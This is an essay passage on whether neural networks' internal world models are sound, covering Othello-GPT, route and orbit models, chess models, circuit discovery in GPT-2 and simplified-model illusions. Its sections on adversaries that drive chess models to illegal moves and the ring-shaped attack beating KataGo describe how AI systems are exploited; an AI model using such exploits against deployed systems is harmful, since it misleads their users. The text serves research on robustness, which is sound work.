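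They also tested whether the rules predict specific failures. For each of 48 squares, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal and switched off the neurons whose rules matched one of them, the targeted pattern. The move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where only the targeted pattern made it legal, compared with 0.76% of cases where only the other pattern did. This tenfold difference is good evidence that the rules describe real causes. But the move kept more than 1% of its original probability in over 90% of the targeted cases, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the model has other mechanisms they have not found. They say their method can't describe one such group, the circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move, which Maar studied in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025).

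### Why a transformer cannot simply replay the game

A person or an ordinary program would work out the board by replaying the game. After 40 moves this takes 40 steps in sequence, because the discs captured on move 40 depend on the colours after move 39. Othello-GPT has only eight layers to work out the board and predict a legal next move.

It is hard for the model to reuse its board for move 39 when computing the board for move 40, as a commenter on the report by Lin and colleagues explained. When a layer processes a position, it can use earlier positions only as they stood after the previous layers. Suppose the model finishes each board at layer 5. The finished board for move 39 is then available to move 40 only from layer 6, one layer after the board for move 40 is due. The model can therefore use only half-finished versions of earlier boards, so a part of the network that cleanly calculates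 captures would need its own past results before they were available.

The commenter suggested that "half-finished" here means probably right according to rough rules, which is what Lin and colleagues observed. The model could instead compute one half of the board before the other, but this would waste capacity whenever play stayed in one half. Someone agreed in a reply that the model may already be close to the best its design allows.

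The argument explains why this network would learn local rules, but it doesn't apply to a model that writes out the board after every move, because such a model can read the finished board from its input. The argument also doesn't show that local rules must be unsound. The Pentium's division table was a long list of local rules too, and the chip would have divided correctly if the list had been complete. But such a list is harder to check than a uniform rule, because someone has to check every entry and how the entries interact, instead of proving one rule for the whole board.

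If all the local rules were copies of a few patterns, shifted across the board, one could check just the patterns. Another reader suggested that a long list of rules may still count as one algorithm if a short description generates it. Lin and colleagues found that the rule for A4 doesn't carry over to other parts of the board, which gives little support to this idea. Perhaps the model learned separate rules only because it had room for them, and a smaller one would have to find something more general. *I trained OthelloGPT-small* describes a network with 600,000 weights that predicts legal moves on a 6 × 6 board with 99.3% accuracy, but accuracy alone can't show which kind of rules the network uses.

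### Games unlike the training games

If the model relies on rules that are usually right, its reliability should depend on the games it is given. Baldwin tested this with simulated players who chose the legal move nearest to one particular corner 80% of the time. A model trained on their games made legal predictions 99.8% of the time on further games of the same kind. On games of random moves, the figure fell to 98.6%, so errors became about seven times as common although the rules of Othello were the same. Probes could still read the board from this model with high accuracy. Baldwin's figures don't show whether the extra errors arose in computing the board or in choosing moves from it.

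Vafa and others found a worse problem in the version of Othello-GPT trained on human games, as summarised in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026). This version can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another, even though both lead to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced became invalid. The version trained on random games did not have this weakness, probably because random play covers far more of the possible games.

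Even that version makes mistakes when it generates whole games. Cao and colleagues had it produce 1,000 games, drawing each move at random according to the model's probabilities, and 885 were legal throughout, or about one illegal move in 500. If the model had always played its top choice, the 0.01% error rate would imply an illegal move in roughly one game in 170, assuming errors are spread evenly. The error rate a user faces therefore depends on how she draws moves from the model, and she cannot tell from either figure which games will be free of illegal moves.

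One could instead check each game individually. Cao and colleagues replaced single moves in ordinary games with illegal ones and tried to detect the change from the model's activations. A linear probe trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.94. A second detector used no labelled examples and measured how far the activations shifted from one move to the next. It reached only about 0.68, or 0.75 after the researchers translated the activations into more interpretable features. Because the researchers inserted the illegal moves, these results measure how well one can detect invalid inputs, which may differ from detecting the model's own mistakes on valid ones.

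### Other networks and altered rules

Different networks develop an internal board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello moves. They conclude that all seven learned the layout of the board as well as the game, with accuracies of up to 99%, and that the board features were very similar across models. Other researchers have found comparable boards in models trained on chess. A network trained to predict moves will therefore probably learn to represent the board, but different sets of local rules could still produce similar boards.

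In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) varied the game rather than the network. They defined a game by its starting board, a rule for which moves are legal and a rule for how a move changes the board. They trained small transformers on single games and on equal mixtures of two games, without labelling which game each list of moves came from.

| Game | How it differs from Othello |
|---|---|
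| NoMidFlip | A move changes the colour of only the two outermost discs in a captured line |
| DelFlank | A move is legal next to any disc of the player's own colour, and captured discs leave the board; the starting discs are spread out |
| Iago | The rules are the same, but the symbols for the squares are scrambled |

The models trained on mixtures used largely the same internal board for both games. Edits made with a probe for one game worked nearly as well on the other. The model trained on Othello and Iago had learned the same structure under both sets of symbols. The similarity between the two games' probe directions was 0.03, on a scale where 1 means identical. After the best rotation at each layer, it was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way.

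The same moves sometimes produce different boards in the two games. If a player captures four discs in a line, all four flip in Othello, but only the outer two flip in NoMidFlip. Chawla and colleagues found a small circuit in the middle layers that detects such conflicts and selects which rules to apply. They gave the model lists of moves that were legal in both games and measured the probability it assigned to next moves that were legal in only one. Moves legal only in Othello received 48% of that probability. Steering the circuit raised this share to 68% or lowered it to 1%, depending on the direction.

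Disabling the circuit reduced the total probability on valid moves only from 99.9% to 96.4%, but it raised the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.01% to 1.15%. Chawla and colleagues warn that a model's behaviour where two sets of rules agree reveals little about how it handles the rare inputs where they conflict. A researcher who had studied only the common inputs could have described the shared board accurately and missed the circuit.

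The mixture of Othello and DelFlank gives the clearest case of a board that is accurate only on familiar games. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19 to still be legal in Othello at move 10, and at most about one after move 12. Probes for the DelFlank board were highly accurate on ordinary DelFlank games. But on lists of moves that were legal in both games, their accuracy at one middle layer was only about 67%, while probes for the Othello board reached about 99%. Steering the model towards DelFlank in an early layer raised the DelFlank probes' accuracy to 77%.

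This barely raises the model's training loss, because a long list of moves that fits both games almost certainly comes from Othello. But each of these lists is also a legal DelFlank game. Someone who had tested the probes on a million random DelFlank games would probably have concluded that the model tracks the board throughout DelFlank, and would have been wrong about these games.

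## Chess, Go and street maps: accurate models that fail off the usual path

Chawla and colleagues exposed the fault in the DelFlank board only because they gave the model games that random play almost never produces. Other researchers have deliberately searched for such faults in models with excellent test scores by choosing valid inputs that lead away from the training distribution.

### A street map that fits no city

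Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned New York taxi trips into lists of directions. Each list gives an origin and a destination in Manhattan, then the compass direction of every step and a marker for arrival. Without providing a map, they trained transformers to predict the next direction from three kinds of route: shortest routes, routes that are shortest after small random changes to the street lengths, and random walks.

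The models did very well on the usual tests. Given new pairs of origin and destination, they generated valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible. Nearly all predicted next turns were legal, and a probe could read the current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to show why a high rate of legal next steps is weak evidence that a model has learned the rules. Two players drop discs into a grid with 7 columns and 1,000 rows until the grid is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A perfect score on every possible input would prove that a program follows the rules, but a program can score almost perfectly without using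 them at all.

They therefore compared whole continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different places, some continuations are legal after only one of the routes, and the model should allow those only after that route. In the table, 1 is a perfect score on either test. The last four columns give the share of routes that were valid when the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen direction with a random legal one, always keeping the destination within reach.

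| Training routes | Same place | Different places | No detours | 1% of steps | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The model handles detours worse than the drop to 69% suggests. The shortest-path routes used in training average about 41 symbols, so with detours at 1% of steps, about two-thirds of such routes would have no detour. A single detour was apparently enough to make most of the others fail.

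Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from the routes that each model generated, using real streets wherever these could explain a route. The map for the model trained on random walks contains streets that run in physically impossible directions and streets that would need flyovers. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate, the map reconstructed from them was much closer to Manhattan. The model's few errors are therefore not just random slips in following a correct map. Even so, this model handled frequent detours well, so a model with an incoherent map can still be useful for some purposes.

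The probe results suggest that the model keeps track of its location and then chooses among the streets there. A user who accepted this general account would have expected the model to cope with detours. The same-place test would have given her reason to doubt that, because it shows that the model's predictions at an intersection depend on the route taken to get there. The test describes the model's behaviour over a whole class of routes but doesn't identify its algorithm. An explanation of a single turn might also have helped if it showed that the model's internal location was wrong after a detour, but the probe scores are for ordinary routes and don't establish whether that happens.

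Language models of the time had a similar weakness. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues determined the answer, but it scored only 0.21 on the same-place test, in which two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

A model can also predict one thing accurately by a method that doesn't carry over to related questions. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on simulated planets orbiting their suns. Its predictions of later positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits too, by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the two bodies,

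F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

To test whether the model had learned anything like Newton's mechanics, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small number of true forces and had it predict the rest. A model that already represents masses, velocities and relative positions should need few examples, because the force is a simple function of these. After training on 1% of the forces in our solar system, the model predicted the others poorly.

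They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions, the program found Newton's law every time.

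This is good evidence that the transformer had not based its predictions on Newton's quantities. The orbit predictions could still be sound, since a method based on ellipses can be accurate for every undisturbed orbit. The experiment also changed the model's weights, so it measures what the model learns easily and is only indirect evidence of how it computed the orbits.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an arbitrary symbol, so the model had to learn which intervals were next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned this only roughly. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from the model's representation of its symbol had an R² of about 0.86. The force law requires accurate distances, which a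 model can't compute without accurate positions.

Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers plain numbers instead, and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up. The models then learned different methods depending on how many past positions they could use. With a long history, they fitted an ellipse to all the earlier points. With a short one, they developed internal representations of force. A short history is enough for Newton's method because, over a small time step Δt, the last two positions determine the next:

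r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Here r(t) is the planet's position and a(t) is its acceleration due to gravity.

Both methods work on an undisturbed orbit. But if a passing star pushes a planet onto a new path, an ellipse fitted to points from before and after the encounter will be wrong, while Newton's method will work again once the star is far away and there are two positions on the new path. A user with a general account of each model's method would know which model to rely on after such an encounter. She could also see from a feature attribution for one prediction that it depends on positions from long before the encounter, but she would have to know enough physics to see why this is a problem.

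### Steering chess models towards illegal moves

Chess allows a stricter test, because a program can check every move against the rules. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, give a formal definition of soundness. Let s be a sequence of moves, W(s) the set of legal next moves, and m(s) the move that the model chooses. The model is sound if

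m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal sequence s after which a legal move exists.

The domain is all of legal chess. The definition doesn't require that the model can produce every legal move. That requirement would be too strict, because E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that learning a language exactly from examples alone is impossible in general. But Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that learning to produce only valid sequences is possible in principle.

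Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models of the same design, each with 86 million weights. They used six collections of games: three of random legal moves, one of high-quality games, one of games played by the chess program Stockfish, and one of 16 million human games from Lichess. For each collection, they trained one model to predict the next move and another to give equal probability to all legal moves. They also trained a second version of each model together with a probe that reads the board. On new games from the same source, the models trained on the largest collections chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

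The researchers then had each model play Black against an adversary that makes only legal moves. Before each turn, the strongest adversary considers every legal move a and chooses the one that maximises

max M(b | s, a) over all illegal replies b

where M(b | s, a) is the probability that the model gives to reply b after the game so far and the move a. The adversary succeeds if the model ever makes an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over. Each model played 1,000 games, which began with ten-move openings from its own training data.

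None of the 24 models was sound. One model trained on 10 million random games chose legal moves 99.86% of the time in the ordinary test, but the strongest adversary succeeded against it in 97.2% of games. In about half of these successes, the model wrongly predicted that the game had ended. The two percentages differ so much partly because the first is a share of moves and the second is a share of whole games.

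The model trained to predict the next move in Lichess games seemed much more robust. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that its tendency to pick sensible moves kept the games close to familiar play, so they started new games with random legal moves by both sides.

| Opening | Strongest adversary succeeds | Random moves by White succeed |
|---|---|---|
| From the training games | about 38% | 11% |
| 20 random moves (10 per player) | 67% | 24% |
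| 40 random moves | 79% | 36% |
| 60 random moves | 86% | 50% |

The column for random moves shows that unfamiliar positions cause many of the failures, even when no one is looking for the model's weaknesses. The failure rate for familiar openings can also exceed 38%. A variant of the adversary that considers the total probability of illegal replies succeeded in 48% of games, and the model broke the rules in 43% when it played both sides. A search like this can show that a model is unsound, but it can't establish soundness the way the proofs that cover every input in a small region can.

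Many models also became unreliable abruptly once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data. A user who thought the model had learned the rules of chess would not have expected this, because the rules don't change at that point. She could have predicted the failure if she had known that the model's method depended on the length of the game.

### Whether the models use the board that a probe finds

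Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether the board that a probe reads from the model affects the model's move. They used another adversary, which chooses moves that make the probe's reading as wrong as possible. It provoked an illegal move from the Lichess model in only about 6% of games, fewer than when White moved at random. Those illegal moves would have been legal on the probe's board only 19% of the time, so they were usually not sensible moves for a misread board.

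Balogh and Jelasity also compared two gradients at the last layer, one for the probe's error and one for the move predictor's error. Each gradient is the direction of change in the activations that increases the error fastest. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average cosine was between 0 and 0.034 for every model. The activations have 768 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so the probe and the move predictor seem to use unrelated parts of the activations.

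In Othello-GPT, by contrast, edits to the internal board changed the predicted moves as expected. Both results can be right because the experiments involved different layers. By a network's last layer, the move is almost fully calculated, and no layers remain that could use the board. The Othello experiment edited the board in earlier layers, so later layers could still respond to the change. A chess model might likewise use a board in its middle layers, even if the traces of that board in the last layer no longer affect the output.

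The probe-based adversary is also a less direct test than an edit. It looks for games in which the probe is wrong, but the error may come from the probe rather than the model. The ordinary probe for the Lichess model was wrong on about 8% of occupied squares. It also labelled pieces as white or black, whereas linear probes for Othello-GPT work much better when they label pieces as "mine" or "yours".

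Chess is also more complicated than Othello. A model can represent the board correctly and still misapply the rules, for example by making a move that leaves its king in check. Trying to move a piece that had no legal move was among the most common errors. The Othello experiments showed that the model's internal board influences its moves, which doesn't imply that all its moves will be legal.

The joint training results are harder to reconcile with the idea that an accurate internal board makes a model reliable. When Balogh and Jelasity trained the Lichess model together with a probe, the probe could read the board from the model's activations almost perfectly in ordinary games, but the strongest adversary still got the model to break the rules in about 35% of games from familiar openings and 66% after 20 random moves. Editing the middle layers of these models would show whether they use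 an internal board at all.

A general account based only on the probe's accuracy would therefore have given a user false confidence. Reading the internal board for a single game would have been more useful, because most of the illegal moves that the probe-based adversary provoked were also illegal on the probe's board. Checking each move against that board would have exposed them.

### Training a model to report the board itself

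Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, trained four kinds of network on about 10 million Lichess games. The networks' only task was to give the complete state of the game after every move, as 75 labels covering the 64 squares, whose turn it is, castling and en passant rights, and two move counters. An answer counts as correct only if all 75 labels are right. The table gives the range of results for the largest network of each kind (35 to 43 million weights).

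| Test games | States fully correct | Games correct throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | 99.95–99.99% | 99.0–99.8% |
| Random games cut to human lengths | 96.6–99.0% | 74–89% |
| Random games at full length | 61–81% | 4–11% |

The networks generalise less well to positions from random play than to new positions from human play. In human games, they were correct on 99.93% to 99.98% of states even when the training games had never reached the same position, so new positions alone don't explain the drop on random games. New moves don't explain it either, because every move code in the random games also occurs in the training data.

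Length causes much of the remaining difference. The full random games average about 328 moves, counting both players, compared with 69 for the human games. A Gated DeltaNet did worst on the full random games, where it got everything except the counters right in 87% of states, but both counters right in only 66%. It had the second-best score on random games cut to human lengths, so a ranking of models on one kind of unfamiliar input can be wrong for another.

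Larger networks were much more accurate. The smallest, with about 3 million weights, gave the correct state for only 12% to 26% of positions in the shortened random games, compared with at least 96.6% for the largest. This is the most encouraging result in the chess studies, and still larger networks might do better. However, testing only on familiar kinds of games can miss large differences between networks. The largest networks differed by only 0.04 percentage points on human games, but on the shortened random games the worst of them made more than three times as many errors as the best.

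Earlier work found that general-purpose language models also lose track of the board. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to write out the board after 5 to 50 moves of real games. They then generated random four-move continuations that were legal on GPT-4o's board and checked whether they were also legal on the true one. The share that were legal on both fell from about 60% for the shortest games to 1.5% for the longest. On the same boards, the share of single next moves that were legal stayed near 100%, so testing only single moves would have missed most of the problem.

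With a general account of how a network stores the move counters, a user could have predicted at what point they would fail. She could also catch errors in a single game by checking that each reported state follows from the previous one and the move just played. If every step from the initial position passes, the final state must be correct. This resembles checking the remainder at each step of a Pentium division. But anyone who can check a game this way knows the rules well enough to work out the board without the network. The same is true of anyone who can compare a chess model's move with its internal board.

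### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and combines this with a search through possible continuations. The program enforces the rules, so its moves are always legal. The user relies on the moves being good and the estimates being accurate.

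In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to exploit KataGo's mistakes. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then gradually surrounds it. KataGo doesn't defend the group until it is too late. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo's search examined 4,096 positions per move, enough for superhuman play. It could still win when KataGo examined 10 million. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

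The cause is only partly understood. The attack also works against other leading programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt, which suggests a shared weakness. All of them used convolutional networks, which build up a representation of the board from small neighbouring patches. To test whether this was the cause, the researchers trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. The program reached nearly superhuman strength but was still vulnerable to the original attack (*Vision transformer*), so the weakness does not require convolution.

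Wang and colleagues also studied KataGo's activations on ring-shaped and other groups, but this work has not revealed the algorithm KataGo uses to judge whether a group is safe. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* wrote that KataGo may either have nearly the right concepts, with one or two errors that more training could fix, or have so many errors that a new adversary can always find another. The commenter hoped interpretability researchers would discover the algorithm but presumed the network was too large for existing methods.

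Attempts to fix the weakness partly support the more pessimistic possibility. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on hand-written positions based on the attack. By May 2023, a KataGo network playing without any search beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games. But *Beyond the Board* reports that after further training, the adversary beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and in 27% when it examined 65,536. The researchers also found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. *Positional adversarial training* reports that this attack succeeds 91% of the time when KataGo examines 512 positions per move.

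KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training data in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary that uses a larger, oblong ring (*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, 2024). It won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

Repeated rounds of training against new adversaries did somewhat better. *Iterated adversarial training* reports that one attack on a network trained this way won 81% of games when the network searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. New attacks also took more compute to find against the defended networks. The defences reduced the weakness, but none that Tseng and colleagues tested removed it. The latest KataGo network they attacked was from May 2024, so their results don't show how well newer ones would resist a newly trained adversary.

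A general account of how KataGo judges groups could have revealed the problem before it caused any losses. Suppose, for illustration, that the network estimated a group's safety by passing counts of nearby empty points from stone to stone. In a ring, the same count could travel around and be added twice, making the group look safer than it is. Someone who knew this would have tested rings first. KataGo's record against human players did not reveal the problem because those players rarely built rings.

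An explanation of a single move might also have exposed the flaw, if it showed that KataGo was treating the surrounded ring as safe. Tseng and colleagues note that humans can easily handle these positions correctly, so a competent player would have had good reason to object. But people consult KataGo because it is usually right when they disagree with it, so a player who saw this explanation during a game could reasonably have concluded that she was wrong.

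## Whether an account found on some inputs holds on others

The rules of chess determine which games a general account of a chess model has to cover, but language has no such rules. To study how a language model does a task, researchers usually examine it on sentences written from a few templates and present the result as the way the model does the task. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a higher standard, defining understanding a network partly as the ability to predict its behaviour from knowledge of its mechanisms, "even on arbitrary inputs". They also note that work on general accounts starts from the hypothesis that networks generalise by sharing computation across inputs. If a model uses different computations for sentences that people regard as the same task, an account found on some of them may be wrong about the rest.

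### One circuit for choosing between two names

In the best-known test case, a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object. In 2022 Wang, Variengien and colleagues, in *Interpretability in the Wild*, reported a circuit for it in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They described the algorithm in three steps: find all the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

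The circuit contains 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use this to direct attention away from "John". A third group, the name movers, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, and GPT-2 scored the right name higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of them. To test the circuit, they replaced the activations of all heads outside it with averages from sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. The right name kept 87% of its average lead.

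They then used the account to design sentences that should cause errors. In one example, John and Mary go to the store, an extra sentence says that Mary had a good day, and the text stops just before naming the person to whom John gives a bottle of milk. Both names occur twice, so the three steps leave no name to output. GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of such sentences, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ones. When the extra sentence repeated the giver's name instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length alone did not increase errors.

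The account therefore correctly predicted a weakness, although Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without it. The account doesn't explain why the model still preferred the right name about three-quarters of the time. Some heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern that could not occur in the original sentences.

### How an average can describe a mechanism that no prompt uses

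Later researchers automated the search for circuits. A typical program scores every connection in the network by its effect on the answer to each prompt, averages each connection's scores over many prompts, and keeps the connections whose averages are farthest from zero.

Averaging scores across prompts can produce a misleading circuit. Suppose the model uses connections A and C on half of the prompts, where A scores 10 and C scores 6. On the other half it uses B and D, where B scores 10 and D scores 6. A and B then average 5, while C and D average 3, so a circuit of two connections will consist of A and B, which the model never uses together. Averaging can also hide a connection that matters on every prompt. If a connection scores 8 on half of the prompts and −8 on the rest, its average is zero and the program discards it.

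Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that real models switch circuits in this way. One of their tasks was subject–verb agreement, where "The books on the table" needs a plural verb. They found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 sentences from different templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. They conclude that many earlier studies wrongly assumed that a model has a single circuit for each task.

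### Tracing the circuit for each prompt

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a circuit for each prompt from a single run of the original model. Unlike attribution graphs, this method doesn't require a second network to replace parts of the original.

The method explains why a head at position d attends to position s. Before the head converts its scores into shares of attention, the score for this pair is

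Σₖ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s)

where x_d and x_s are the activations at the two positions. The paired directions uₖ and vₖ and the strengths σₖ come from the head's weights, so they are the same for every prompt. A pair of directions contributes most when the activations at both positions are large along it.

The activations at each position are a sum of the outputs of earlier parts of the network, so the score splits into contributions that each come from one earlier part along one direction. Franco and colleagues call these contributions signals. They rank the signals by estimated effect on the share of attention the head gives to a position, then remove them from the top down until that share falls below a threshold. The removed signals explain why the head attended to that position. The program starts with the parts that directly affect the answer and repeats the procedure backwards through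 the network.

Tracing takes 5 to 10 seconds per prompt for the smaller models. But the program doesn't trace what caused a perceptron to produce a signal, and its threshold is a rule of thumb.

For the main experiment, Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 indirect object prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. The recipient is named first in one order ("Mary and John … John gave") and second in the other ("John and Mary … John gave"). The researchers traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly and grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared.

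| Model | What the groups of circuits correspond to | Share of signals judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Name order | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | Wording | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | Neither, though name order has some influence | 31% |

GPT-2's circuits for the two name orders share many signals but differ at one of the name movers Wang and colleagues had identified. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the researchers' software describes as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head adds the same signal at the final "to", and the match draws the name mover's attention to "Kelly".

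In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the recipient is the first item, so this method would pick the wrong name. The name mover instead responds to more general cues about repeated or parallel structure. The combined signals it receives at "to" in the two cases have a negative cosine, so they point in partly opposite directions. An account that lists only the heads would not show this difference.

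The descriptions of the signals are less well supported than the groups. A language model wrote each description after reading the texts in which the signal was strongest. A judge, also a language model, then used the description to try to tell those texts from random ones. A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted the strong examples significantly more often than the random ones. This test is lenient, because even a vague description can pass it. The judge's median accuracy was 0.70 for GPT-2 and 0.60 for Gemma. Even by this standard, more than two-thirds of the signals in Gemma, the largest of the three models, have no usable description.

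A second experiment used mGPT, a multilingual model, and 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model used mostly the same heads and perceptrons in all four languages. Its circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, so some signals must be specific to a language. The Spanish and Portuguese circuits were the most mixed. Across the six pairs of languages, the distance between circuits correlated with the difference in syntax (0.83) and with distance in the language family tree (0.88). Six pairs are too few to establish the pattern, although Gemma gave similar figures.

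### Groups of circuits as smaller domains

For GPT-2, a researcher could use the groups to narrow a general account, giving one account for sentences that name the recipient first and another for sentences that name the giver first, instead of one for all indirect object sentences. A user can tell which applies by reading the sentence. Franco and colleagues represent each group by the circuit closest to all the others in it. Unlike an average, this is a circuit the model used on some prompt.

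This works less well for the other two models. Pythia's domains are particular wordings, so a sentence with a new wording may belong to none of them. Gemma's groups don't correspond to any property that the researchers labelled, so a user would have to trace her own prompt to find its group. Even then, a match would be limited evidence that the answer is right, because the groups contain only prompts that the model answered correctly and don't show whether the model uses the same circuits when it fails.

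Wu and colleagues are pessimistic about describing circuits template by template, because people can phrase a task in endlessly many ways. They also tested models trained to have few active connections, since this training might force one circuit to handle every template, but found no strong evidence that it solved the problem.

Larger models may depend less on wording. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines models with 7 and 12 billion weights that rate texts on a scale. In one comparison, which reworded the instruction, the old and new circuits overlapped by 74.9%. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by only 65–70%, so the rewording made no more difference than a new sample would. But in another comparison, which also renamed the labels in the prompt, the circuits overlapped by 39–56%, depending on circuit size. These circuits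 also combine many prompts, which could hide the kind of variation that Franco and colleagues found.

### Simplified models that stop matching the original

Researchers often simplify a network before they describe it, for example by keeping only the directions along which its activations vary most. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified versions still match the original on unfamiliar inputs.

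In one study, researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. After "[()", for example, that is the square one. In the trained models, the first layer appeared to work out the nesting depth at each position, and the second appeared to attend to the most recent bracket at the current depth.

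Friedman and colleagues reduced the activations that control attention in the second layer to four dimensions, chosen using 1,000 training sequences. On familiar nesting patterns, the reduced model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the reduced model often made different predictions. A researcher who had studied the reduced model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

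Another simplification, which put all the attention on the single position with the highest score, led to the opposite mistake. The simplified model matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better than it when the nesting was deeper than in training.

The four dimensions seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether the depth is odd or even, which are usually enough on familiar sequences. New patterns depend on finer differences, which the simplification discards because they account for little of the variation in the training data.

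The problem also appeared in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java programs. After one attention head was simplified, the model's predictions for words that had occurred earlier in the program matched the original's 75% of the time on Java, but as little as 61% on languages absent from training. This head seems to find and copy earlier text. The gap was smaller for spaces and common keywords, which a model can often predict from nearby characters. Simplified models therefore did worst on the predictions that most resemble steps of an algorithm, the ones a general account is supposed to explain.

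### Many accounts that fit equally well

The toy network of Hadad and colleagues had two circuits that each matched it on every input. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found far more such circuits in a network trained to compute exclusive-or. With two hidden layers of three units each, the network is small enough for a program to list every circuit in it.

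The program found 85 circuits that do the task perfectly by themselves. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations as a set of logic gates, all consistent with its activations, for a total of 45,543. Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for exclusive-or and searching for groups of units that might carry out their steps. Both algorithms passed the intervention test perfectly, and the search found 159 ways to locate them in the network.

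The median number of competing circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. It fell when one network had to learn up to four functions at once, perhaps because a network with more to learn has less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that networks this small may be a poor guide to language models, but they ask anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale to show why. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

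All 45,543 interpretations agree on the four combinations of 0 and 1, so the choice between them doesn't matter for predicting the network's behaviour on those inputs. But they may predict different answers for an input of 0.5. Each interpretation divides the units' activations into those that count as 0 and those that count as 1, and different interpretations can divide them at different points.

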